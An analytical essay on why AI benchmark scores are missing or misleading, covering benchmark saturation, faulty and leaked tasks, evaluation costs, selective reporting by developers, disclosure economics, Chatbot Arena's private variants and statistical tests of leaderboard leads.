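Mythos Preview may have passed those problems by working out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or by remembering the human fixes, which would fit OpenAI's second complaint. To check for memorisation, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the human one and estimate the probability of copying. It then removed any problem on which any of the compared models looked suspicious. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed between 8% and 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench variants. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of its 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained.

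This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic saw similar gains on private tests that no training data contains. It is weaker evidence that the 93.9% score is accurate. The check looks for copied code and comments, so a model that has memorised only that the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` could use that name in its own code and pass undetected. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and that it saw some signs of memorisation in all three variants. OpenAI was wrong if it meant that the faulty problems were literally unsolvable, but its argument that the benchmark had stopped measuring coding ability reliably still holds.

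### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks with 731 public problems. OpenAI's contamination check had found leaks there too, though they were rarer and milder. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the next day, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random problems. The most common fault was tests that hardly checked the required function. In one case, the tests came from a version of the software that still had a bug, so a correct solution would fail.

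OpenAI reached much the same view in July. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious problems, then reviewed them in two ways. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it. By then the top score on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no replacement this time. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, complained that companies had been choosing tools based on these scores. A developer that followed OpenAI's advice both times would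 have dropped two coding benchmarks in five months, for reasons unrelated to its latest model's performance.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported one benchmark that had leaked into the training data and left out another. For CharXiv Reasoning, a test on scientific charts, it wrote 100 altered questions of about the same difficulty. The models did better on these than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect and reported the benchmark. It left out MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images that it would normally report, because many of the images had turned up in the training data and it could alter too few of the questions fairly. The omitted score would probably have been high, since leaked material helps a model, but it would have been hard to interpret.

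### The cost of long agent tasks

Saturated and faulty benchmarks push the field towards more expensive tests. Epoch AI recommends that new reasoning benchmarks drop at least one feature of older ones, for instance by using longer tasks or work that is hard to grade, and acknowledges that this takes more time and money. Many testers outside the big companies then cannot afford to run these benchmarks on every new model.

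Some of the best cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Princeton University researchers test AI agents in a common harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes 21,730 rollouts, or attempts at a task, by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. That averages less than $2 per rollout, but some combinations of model and benchmark cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of a frontier model on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants with tools, can cost $2,829 before savings from caching. A copy of the article on traeai adds that an independent researcher, Ndzomga, spent $46,000 on 242 agent runs, or about $190 per run.

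Testers have found ways to make older benchmarks cheaper. DEV Community's *AI Evaluation Is Now a Capital Expense* mentions a method that cut the computation for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while preserving the ranking of models. The method works less well for agent benchmarks, because each task is a long, costly interaction.

Expensive benchmark runs do not necessarily score higher. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one run with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while a run with GPT-5 in a different harness cost $171 and scored 42%. Hugging Face describes another set of tests, costing $22,000 in total, where the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. A score missing because of cost could therefore be high or low. However, testers on a budget are most likely to skip the strongest models at their highest effort settings, so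 the best score published by outsiders may well be lower than the best score a model could get.

Cost mainly reduces the number of third-party scores. A large developer already spends heavily on running its own models, so it is unlikely to leave benchmarks out of a launch table to save a few thousand dollars.

### Private tests and restricted models

Some scores are missing because only a few people have access to both the test and the model, as with the Remote Labor Index. The Mythos Preview card also includes private tests, in which an outside partner ran the model on the partner's own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish, but it failed on another that imitated industrial control systems. Rival models have no scores on those ranges unless the partner tests them too. This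 arrangement doesn't make low scores more likely to be missing than high ones.

Scores can also be missing because a company restricts access to the model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so most researchers could not test it. R&D World suspects that a shortage of computing capacity also played a part. When a company withholds a model because it is unusually capable, the missing scores are probably high, at least in the area that worried the company.

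Access terms can also prevent outsiders from running a particular benchmark. GraphWalks fills a model's context with a network of linked points and asks the model to trace paths through it. Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on the longest version of one task, against 38.7% for Opus 4.6. Half of the problems are longer than Anthropic's public service accepts, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced that result or produced a comparable one for another Claude model.

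### Old harnesses, paused leaderboards and new versions

Benchmarks need maintenance because a harness written for one generation of models may work badly with the next. The tester then has to repair the harness, publish a misleading score or publish nothing.

A benchmark can look unsaturated only because its harness is out of date. One example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results from the original code and data. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better in an updated harness built on Claude Code than in HAL's earlier one, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared CORE-Bench solved.

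Automatic graders can also become outdated. Anthropic had used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade answers on two tests about scientific figures. It found that the grader sometimes failed to produce a correctly formatted verdict, particularly when the model being tested had used tools extensively. These failures lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the answers, so Anthropic replaced the grader and retested its older models.

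At other times a tester leaves the entry empty. Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 on its modified Terminal-Bench but published no result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, explaining that it had struggled to reproduce the best earlier scores, including those from its own tests in February. Whatever the cause, a score from this setup would probably have been too low, so omitting it was fairer to Google than publishing it. A failing harness generally lowers scores, but its failure doesn't show what the model would score on a working one.

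Some scores are missing because a leaderboard's maintainers stop adding models. The HAL team has paused adding new models to its leaderboard, according to its website. HAL covers nine benchmarks, so the pause can leave every later model missing nine scores unless somebody else runs the tests. The pause is unrelated to how those models perform. Later models tend to be stronger, so their scores would often be higher than the last ones on the leaderboard.

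Developers may stop reporting a benchmark when a new version comes out. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had some ambiguous tasks, and its tight time limits penalised models that think for longer. Its maintainers were correcting the tasks for version 2.1 when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The model scored 82% on version 2.0. With the latest corrections and a four-hour limit, about four times the original, it scored 92.1%. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. A developer who reports only the newer version leaves out the older score, which would have been lower.

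The inference reverses when the replacement benchmark is harder. Anthropic describes the AIME mathematics competition as saturated, and its Mythos Preview card replaces it with the more advanced USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which Opus 4.6 scored only 42.3%. An AIME score missing from such a report would almost certainly be near the ceiling.

### Releases that outpace independent testing

Developers can test a model before release, but most outsiders have to wait until afterwards, so independent results lag by weeks or months. By then, the company may have released its next model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7. Once a successor is out, a tester with limited money has good reason to test that instead, and the gap for the older model becomes permanent.

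Better software shortens the delay. HAL's harness runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. But the tester still has to pay for the runs, adapt the harness to the new model and check the output.

Early access can help outsiders keep up, but they may end up scoring the wrong version of a model. Some organisations evaluated an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI describes as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and opinions changed after the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. *How good is Mythos?* had judged the two models essentially tied on every comparable cyber evaluation, relying on outside results because Anthropic's card gave little basis for comparing Mythos Preview with public models. In this case, a missing score would have misled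 people less than a score from an unlabelled early version.

If a model wasn't tested on a benchmark because of timing, its score would probably fall between those of its predecessor and its successor. Exceptions are fairly common, since a new version can get worse at some tasks.

### Lack of interest and poor results

Developers have little reason to report a test that customers don't ask about. They rarely say that they ignored a benchmark, so the evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores cluster, as one would expect if developers chose tests by how much attention they get. Agarwal and Jain warn that a funder who counts only published scores would miss progress where independent testing is weakest.

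A score missing for lack of interest could be higher or lower than the model's other results suggest. It might be somewhat lower because companies have no incentive to train for a test that nobody follows, but it would also be free of the inflation that comes from training for a popular one.

The last cause is a poor result, which a company leaves out of its launch table. Companies have an obvious incentive to do this, but clear public examples are scarce because a company that hides a score has no reason to leave a record of it. The evidence available to outsiders is usually ambiguous. For example, R&D World counted Mythos Preview ahead in 17 of 18 benchmarks in Anthropic's card, which could reflect an impressive model or a careful choice of benchmarks.

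Even an omission that looks suspicious may have an innocent explanation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, observed that Anthropic reported no false-positive rate for any of its cyber benchmarks, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. A buyer would want to know this rate, and Anthropic would have a motive to withhold a bad one. But in CyberGym, the largest of those benchmarks, the model has to reproduce flaws that are known to exist. The benchmark includes no flawless code on which to count false alarms, so Anthropic would have needed a different test to measure the rate.

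The table lists what an outsider can look for in each case. "Either" means the cause alone doesn't indicate whether the score would be high or low.

| Cause | Visible trace | Likely direction of the missing score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Earlier scores near the ceiling; the developer calls the test uninformative or moves to a harder one | High |
| Faulty tasks | A published audit; disputes about correct answers | Either; overly strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them |
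| Leaked answers | Models recite tasks or solutions; the developer cites contamination | High, but inflated |
| Cost of long tasks | High published run costs; scores only from developers or for cheaper models | Either; the best settings are the likeliest to be missing |
| Private test set | One team holds the tasks and grades all results | Either |
| Restricted model | The company limits who may use the model | High if the company withheld it for its abilities |
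| Outdated harness | Large gains after a repair; a note about results that testers could not reproduce | Either; the old harness would give too low a score |
| Paused leaderboard | A notice from the maintainers; no new models after a certain date | Either; often above the last scores listed |
| Successor version | Scores continue under a new name or version number | High if the successor is harder; lower than the new score if the successor fixes faults |
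| Releases faster than testing | A newer model appears within weeks; outside scores exist only for its neighbours | Usually between the older and newer models |
| Lack of commercial interest | Few developers have ever reported the test | Either, perhaps slightly low |
| Poor result | Often none; sometimes a gap in a series that the developer otherwise reports | Low |

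## When silence suggests a poor result

A developer that hides a poor result rarely leaves evidence of it, so outsiders have to decide how much to infer from a missing score. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Two papers from 1981 concluded that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, and that sellers who expect this will disclose everything. The reasoning is sound, but its premises hold for only a few AI benchmarks.

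### How disclosure unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can check the contents after the sale at no cost. If the box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

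Disclosure starts with the best results and works down, a process economists call unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If at first only those above 3.8 disclose their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 looks better by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and everyone above that has a reason to disclose. The next average is about 2.2, and this continues until only students with the lowest possible grade have nothing to gain by disclosing.

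To prove this in general, suppose that everyone above some threshold discloses and everyone below it stays silent. This can only last if a person at the threshold gains nothing by disclosing, so the threshold must equal the average result of the silent group. But the average of a group with varied results is always below its best result, so no threshold above the lowest possible result can last.

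Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. He stressed that the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding data, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Applied to benchmarks, the argument assumes that the developer has a result and can publish it truthfully at no cost, and that readers know this and draw the right inference. If all these conditions held, a missing score would always be the lowest possible. They clearly don't always hold, since Anthropic's table has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.4, although the model probably scored about 79%.

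### Developers who may have no result

The premise that fails most often is that the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His explanation, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that some managers may have no information and be unable to prove that they have none. Investors can't tell these managers from those with bad news, so managers with bad news can safely keep quiet.

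Smith's lecture gives the formula. Let p be the probability that the sender has no result, μ the average of all possible results, and F the share of results below the disclosure threshold T. The best estimate of an undisclosed result is then:

estimate = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F × (average result below T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F]

A sender discloses any result better than this estimate, so the threshold T equals the estimate. Exactly one value of T satisfies this equation, and it is always below the overall average.

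For scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, the solution is T = 100√p / (1 + √p). The table shows how quickly unravelling stops as p rises.

| Chance that the developer has no result | Lowest score it would publish (also the best estimate of a missing score) | Share of missing scores that the developer is withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no scores missing |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
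| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

If there is even a 1% chance that the developer has no result, it can hide any score below 9. If the chance is 90%, it hides almost every below-average score, but readers should lower their estimate of a missing score only from 50 to about 49.

The value of p depends on the benchmark. Smith distinguishes between information that a company certainly has, such as its earnings by division, and results that arrive at unpredictable times, such as those of a drug trial. Similarly, a developer almost certainly has a score for a benchmark that it wrote itself or has quoted for its last three models. For one of the hundreds of benchmarks that outsiders have published, p could easily be 90%. A developer can also have a result that it cannot credibly present, for example because the answers had leaked into its training data. Smith notes that the theory treats anyone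 in that position like someone with no information.

Timing complicates the inference further. *Not Only What But also When* extends the theory to two periods, so that a manager can hold back a result in the first and release it in the second. An AI company can likewise leave out a score when it launches a model and first publish it in the successor's results table, where a low score makes the improvement look larger.

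### Costs, crowded tables and trusting readers

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure itself harms the sender. According to Smith, two papers from the early 1980s showed that a sender will then withhold any result if the benefit of disclosing it is smaller than the harm. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the sender will withhold those below twice the harm, measured in points. For example, if publishing a score hurt a developer as much as appearing five points worse, it would withhold every score below 10.

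Adding a number to a web page takes almost no effort, but readers' attention is limited. Milgrom analysed a version in which the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This is closer to a launch table than the box of apples is. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 has 14 benchmarks, while Microsoft's collection contained 712 in August 2026. A result could fall short of a company's 14 best and still be excellent. Unlike Milgrom's items, benchmark percentages aren't directly comparable, so a company's "best" results are more likely to be those where it leads its rivals than those with the highest numbers.

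Readers can trust a published score more when others can easily check it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Benchmark scores fall between these two examples. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark if they have the money and access to the model, but they cannot rerun a company's internal test.

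The remaining premise is that readers draw the right inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using an experiment in which one participant, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted this accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback, so withholding worked better than the theory predicts.

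Such trust can lead to large errors. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that every developer has a result. If readers assume a missing score is the average, 50, developers withhold everything below 50, and the missing scores average 25. If only half of the readers make this mistake and the rest infer correctly, developers withhold scores below 33, and the missing scores average 17. People who read launch posts probably get less feedback than participants in an experiment, because many missing scores are never published.

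Companies also have reasons to disclose poor results. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these theories can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Grossman left out any continuing relationship between seller and buyer, to give the seller the strongest motive to mislead. But AI companies sell to the same customers year after year, and outsiders will test many of their models anyway. Anthropic's table for Mythos Preview covered 18 benchmarks, including one on which the model did not lead.

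### How far a missing score should shift an estimate

Because the premises hold only in part, readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a missing score should change their estimate. The rule requires a prior probability that the result is poor and the omission rates for poor and good results. These rates should cover every cause of omission, including innocent ones such as cost or a saturated test.

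Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model did poorly on a benchmark. The developer nearly always reports this benchmark, omitting good results only 5% of the time but poor ones 50% of the time. If the score is missing, the probability of a poor result is:

0.30 × 0.50 / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.150 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

Now suppose that the developer seldom reports the benchmark, omitting 90% of good results and 97% of poor ones. The same calculation gives:

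0.30 × 0.97 / (0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.291 / 0.921 ≈ 32%

A missing score is strong evidence of a poor result only when developers usually report that benchmark, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two omission rates. The developer omits at least half of its poor results in both examples, but the ratio is 10 for the regularly reported benchmark and about 1.08 for the other.

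A missing score can be weak evidence of a poor result, even when the developer hides every poor result. If the developer also omits 90% of its good results, a missing score raises the probability of a poor one from 30% to just over 32%. If it omits half of its good results, the probability rises to 46%. Omitting half is realistic even for popular benchmarks, since AIME 2025, the most common benchmark in 2025 launch announcements, was absent from just over half of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed.

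Most empty entries are like the seldom reported benchmark. About 92% of all scores are missing in that example, as in Microsoft's full matrix in May 2026. The exceptions are benchmarks that a particular company regularly reports, so the omission rates should be specific to that company and benchmark. These rates can also change suddenly. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and used to report it, so a missing OpenAI score in 2025 would have been suspicious. After the company announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting the benchmark, a missing score was very little evidence of a poor result.

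Selective reporting can distort the published record even when a single missing score is barely informative, as with the seldom reported benchmark. Only 11% of that benchmark's published results are poor, compared with 30% of all results. For the regularly reported benchmark, 18% of published results are poor, so its published record is less flattering. Someone who averages the published scores will overestimate the models.

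### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

The best-known direct evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where outsiders could observe some of the private tests. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings.

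In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model under false names, with no obligation to publish the ratings. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. They found no such variants from academic labs.

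Private testing can raise a published rating because every rating is partly luck. If a company tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will on average be above the variants' true quality. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match.)

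Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, and that the researchers had chosen this figure arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new users vote on the released model.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. The variants Singh and colleagues describe differ in true quality as well as in luck, so a company that finds its best variant through private testing and releases it partly deserves the higher rating. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find and release their best variant. But a competitor that enters only one variant doesn't get this chance. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models with several private entries outranked a stronger family with a single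 entry. Arena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle.

In a live experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without saying that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

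Arena objected that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since the models were identical, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best rating benefits from this noise. The intervals extended about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Choosing the better of two equally good copies would then add about six points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 22. More votes reduce the error, and therefore the gain. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests corresponds to a standard error of about five.

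Collecting new votes after a model's release is a good way to correct for luck, and Arena now does this. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, from September 2025, labels a rating as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new ones arrive. The policy still lets companies test several variants privately. Arena shares those results only with the company and then removes the variants. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had complained about this secrecy when the dispute began, arguing that hiding the unsuccessful variants deprives the public of a useful signal about how well each company is doing.

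Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Arena was defending its product, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed users one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. Singh and colleagues never saw the ratings of other companies' private variants, so they proved that Meta could have chosen the best of 27 variants but not that it did.

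### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

On most leaderboards, outsiders can't count the private variants. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate the largest number of hidden variants a company could have tried before its published lead over a given rival stopped being statistically convincing.

Dividing a model's lead over a rival by the lead's standard error gives a value called z. For a single comparison, a z above about 1.64 passes the usual 5% test. But suppose a company tried 27 variants, none of them better than the rival. If the 27 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%. The company's published lead would need a higher z to be convincing.

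How much higher z must be depends on how similar the variants are. Versions of the same base model tend to get the same questions right, so trying another one adds less to the chance of a lucky high score than trying an independent one would. Under a range of illustrative assumptions, Yang and Chen find that 27 related variants require the same z as 5 to 19 independent ones.

The similarity between model variants is hard to measure, even when anyone can examine the models. Yang and Chen trained several variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between variants was 0.90 with all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, the kind of figure leaderboards use for ranking. GSM8K made up under 9% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the random variation in that average, and the variants agreed less on it. When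 Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random unit, the correlation rose to 0.92. An outsider judging a company's private variants has to assume a value for this correlation.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even without hidden selection, and the median z was 0.17. None of the other three leads passed their main test when they assumed 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, but one passed a simpler correction that makes no assumption about similarity. In their basic calculation, the top-ranked model's lead, with a z of 2.61, would remain convincing with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants but not with 27. On a newer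 version of the leaderboard, a lead with a z of 3.01 passed every test.

Ordinary noise is thus a bigger problem than hidden selection for most neighbouring ranks on a crowded leaderboard. Selection matters for the few leads that look solid. The study does not show that anyone on this leaderboard tested variants in secret, since the figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena. Its guarantee holds only when a developer chooses from a fixed set of variants. A developer that uses its benchmark results to design the next variant could gain a larger advantage. The method also needs question-by-question results for both models, which a launch table doesn't provide.

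### Accurate scores in a selective table

The theory of disclosure assumes that sellers tell the truth about what they disclose, and AI companies seem to do so for at least one benchmark. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's GPQA Diamond score with its own. None of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI had announced 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, while xAI had announced 87.5% for Grok 4 and Epoch AI measured 87%.

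Seven of the eight scores came from developers. Six of those were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was about one point in the developers' favor, which could easily be chance. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison would have missed any inflation smaller than roughly four to six points. Epoch AI mentions that a developer could inflate its score by asking the model each question many times and counting its most common answer, but found no evidence of this.

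The eighth score, for Mistral Large, came from an outside tester because Mistral had not reported one. At 48.6%, it was the lowest of the eight by more than 20 points, as the disclosure argument would predict. But Mistral had endorsed the outside figure, which suggests it was not trying to hide a bad result. The model was also older than most of the others, so a low score was to be expected.

Published scores can all be accurate and still be a biased selection. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but on any one benchmark one leads by a random amount, typically around five points. A company tests both on 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten most favourable to its own model. The table will show its model ahead by about four points on average. An outsider who reruns those ten benchmarks will confirm every score, and will discover that the models are equal only by running the other ten.

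Meta announced a GPQA score of 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch AI measured 67%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Epoch AI's check could not have revealed this, because it covered only one published score for one released model.

Outside testing can show what a company's choice of benchmarks leaves out, as it did when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz listed nine benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs, which he called "somewhat selected", as he says they always are. The new model did well on some benchmarks missing from his list. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous record was 20%, and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by a substantial margin on GDPx. OpenAI may not have had those results at launch, or may have preferred other tests.

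The graphs also left out some of the model's weaknesses. None of the nine benchmarks appears to test mainly writing, and Every, a 30-person company with early access, called Astra "a real step back for writing". OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at launch that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with, but he gave no score for this.

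## Why a missing score is not evidence of difficulty

The lack of a published high score on a benchmark doesn't show that frontier models can't do well on it, though people often argue that it does. Their argument assumes that if a frontier model could do well, someone would have published the score, which is false for most benchmarks. Someone has to run a current model under conditions that let it do its best and then release the result, and often nobody even runs the test. More than 90% of the entries in Microsoft's full score matrix were empty in May 2026, and the models surely didn't fail all those tests.

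The argument is also persuasive partly because "no published high score" is ambiguous. It can describe a benchmark on which ten current models scored below 5%, or one on which nobody has tested a current model. Ten low scores are evidence that a benchmark is hard, but a lack of scores is almost no evidence, because an obscure benchmark would probably lack current scores whether it was hard or easy.

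### Hard for which models?

A benchmark's difficulty is how low models of a given capability score when someone tests them properly. It depends on the model as well as the tasks, so the same tasks can be trivial for one model and nearly impossible for another. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, which entered the table a month earlier, scored 0.17%.

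Reading a benchmark's tasks is a poor substitute for testing a model on them, because people and models find different things hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the problems in this tier, the hardest part of FrontierMath, can take experts weeks. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games designed for an untrained person to finish in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. Yet in early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), while GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% on the games.

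A low score is evidence of difficulty only if the test gave the model a fair chance. When Epoch AI first ran xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4, in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that Epoch AI was in a hurry and sent those eight straight to scoring, which generally meant marking them wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. If it had also solved those eight, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, but the published score doesn't rule it out.

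Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tests difficulty much more thoroughly, on the benchmark's three easier tiers. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on them 32 times with ten times its usual limit on text. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and 46% were solved at least once. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and tried each of them 100 more times without success. It also pooled its GPT-5 runs with 95 others, mostly of other models, and found that 165 of the 290 private problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that even unlimited runs would solve less than 70% of the problems.

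Failure by every model is far better evidence of difficulty than a missing score, but even that evidence needed a large correction. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems. In June 2026 it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed another five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That makes 128 faulty problems in a set where 125 had gone unsolved by any model. The two groups may not be the same problems, and a model can sometimes get a faulty problem right, but faults could account for much of the apparent difficulty.

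### When every developer stops at once

Missing scores are some evidence of difficulty if several developers routinely report a benchmark and all stop at about the same time. Suppose four developers each leave out 20% of their good results and 60% of their poor ones, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the new models all do badly and a 70% chance that they all do well. If the developers decide independently and none of them reports a score, the probability that the models all do badly rises to 97%.

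Developers seldom decide independently whether to report a score, though, because they read the same audits and run into the same score ceilings. If there is even a 5% chance that some shared, innocent reason would keep all four from reporting a score whatever their results, the probability falls from 97% to 59%. OpenAI's call for other developers to drop SWE-bench Verified is one such reason.

The last published scores can help explain why later ones are missing. If they were near the maximum, as with Cybench, the test is probably too easy for newer models. Disappointing results are a more plausible explanation if the last scores were low, nobody has announced a fault in the test, and the developers have all moved to an easier test of the same skill. Even then, the inference applies only to the models whose scores are missing, not to their successors.

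### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark described as "stuck" may be one that models have solved or one that they are all failing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. It has stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but not near that ceiling. Stagnation can come from a limitation that the models share, from noise or from faulty tasks, and better models may end it. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation, because models can pass that level and still differ from one another.

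To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compare the difference with the error they would expect from a test of n tasks:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, the size of the test set. Akhtar and colleagues instead divide by the square root of n, which they call the effective size, so that a few benchmarks with enormous test sets don't dominate the results. They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

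A benchmark with 500 tasks has an effective size of about 22.4. If the top score is 93% and the fifth is 90%, SE is 8.3 points, R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88. If the top score is 8% and the fifth is 5%, SE is 7.4 points, R is 0.41 and the index is 0.85. The benchmark counts as highly saturated in both cases, although the models have nearly solved it in the first and can do few of its tasks in the second.

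The index can't tell these cases apart because it measures only how close together the top scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. They acknowledge that the index can be high even when scores are low. Anyone who uses the index therefore has to look at the scores as well, and the index can't be calculated without them.

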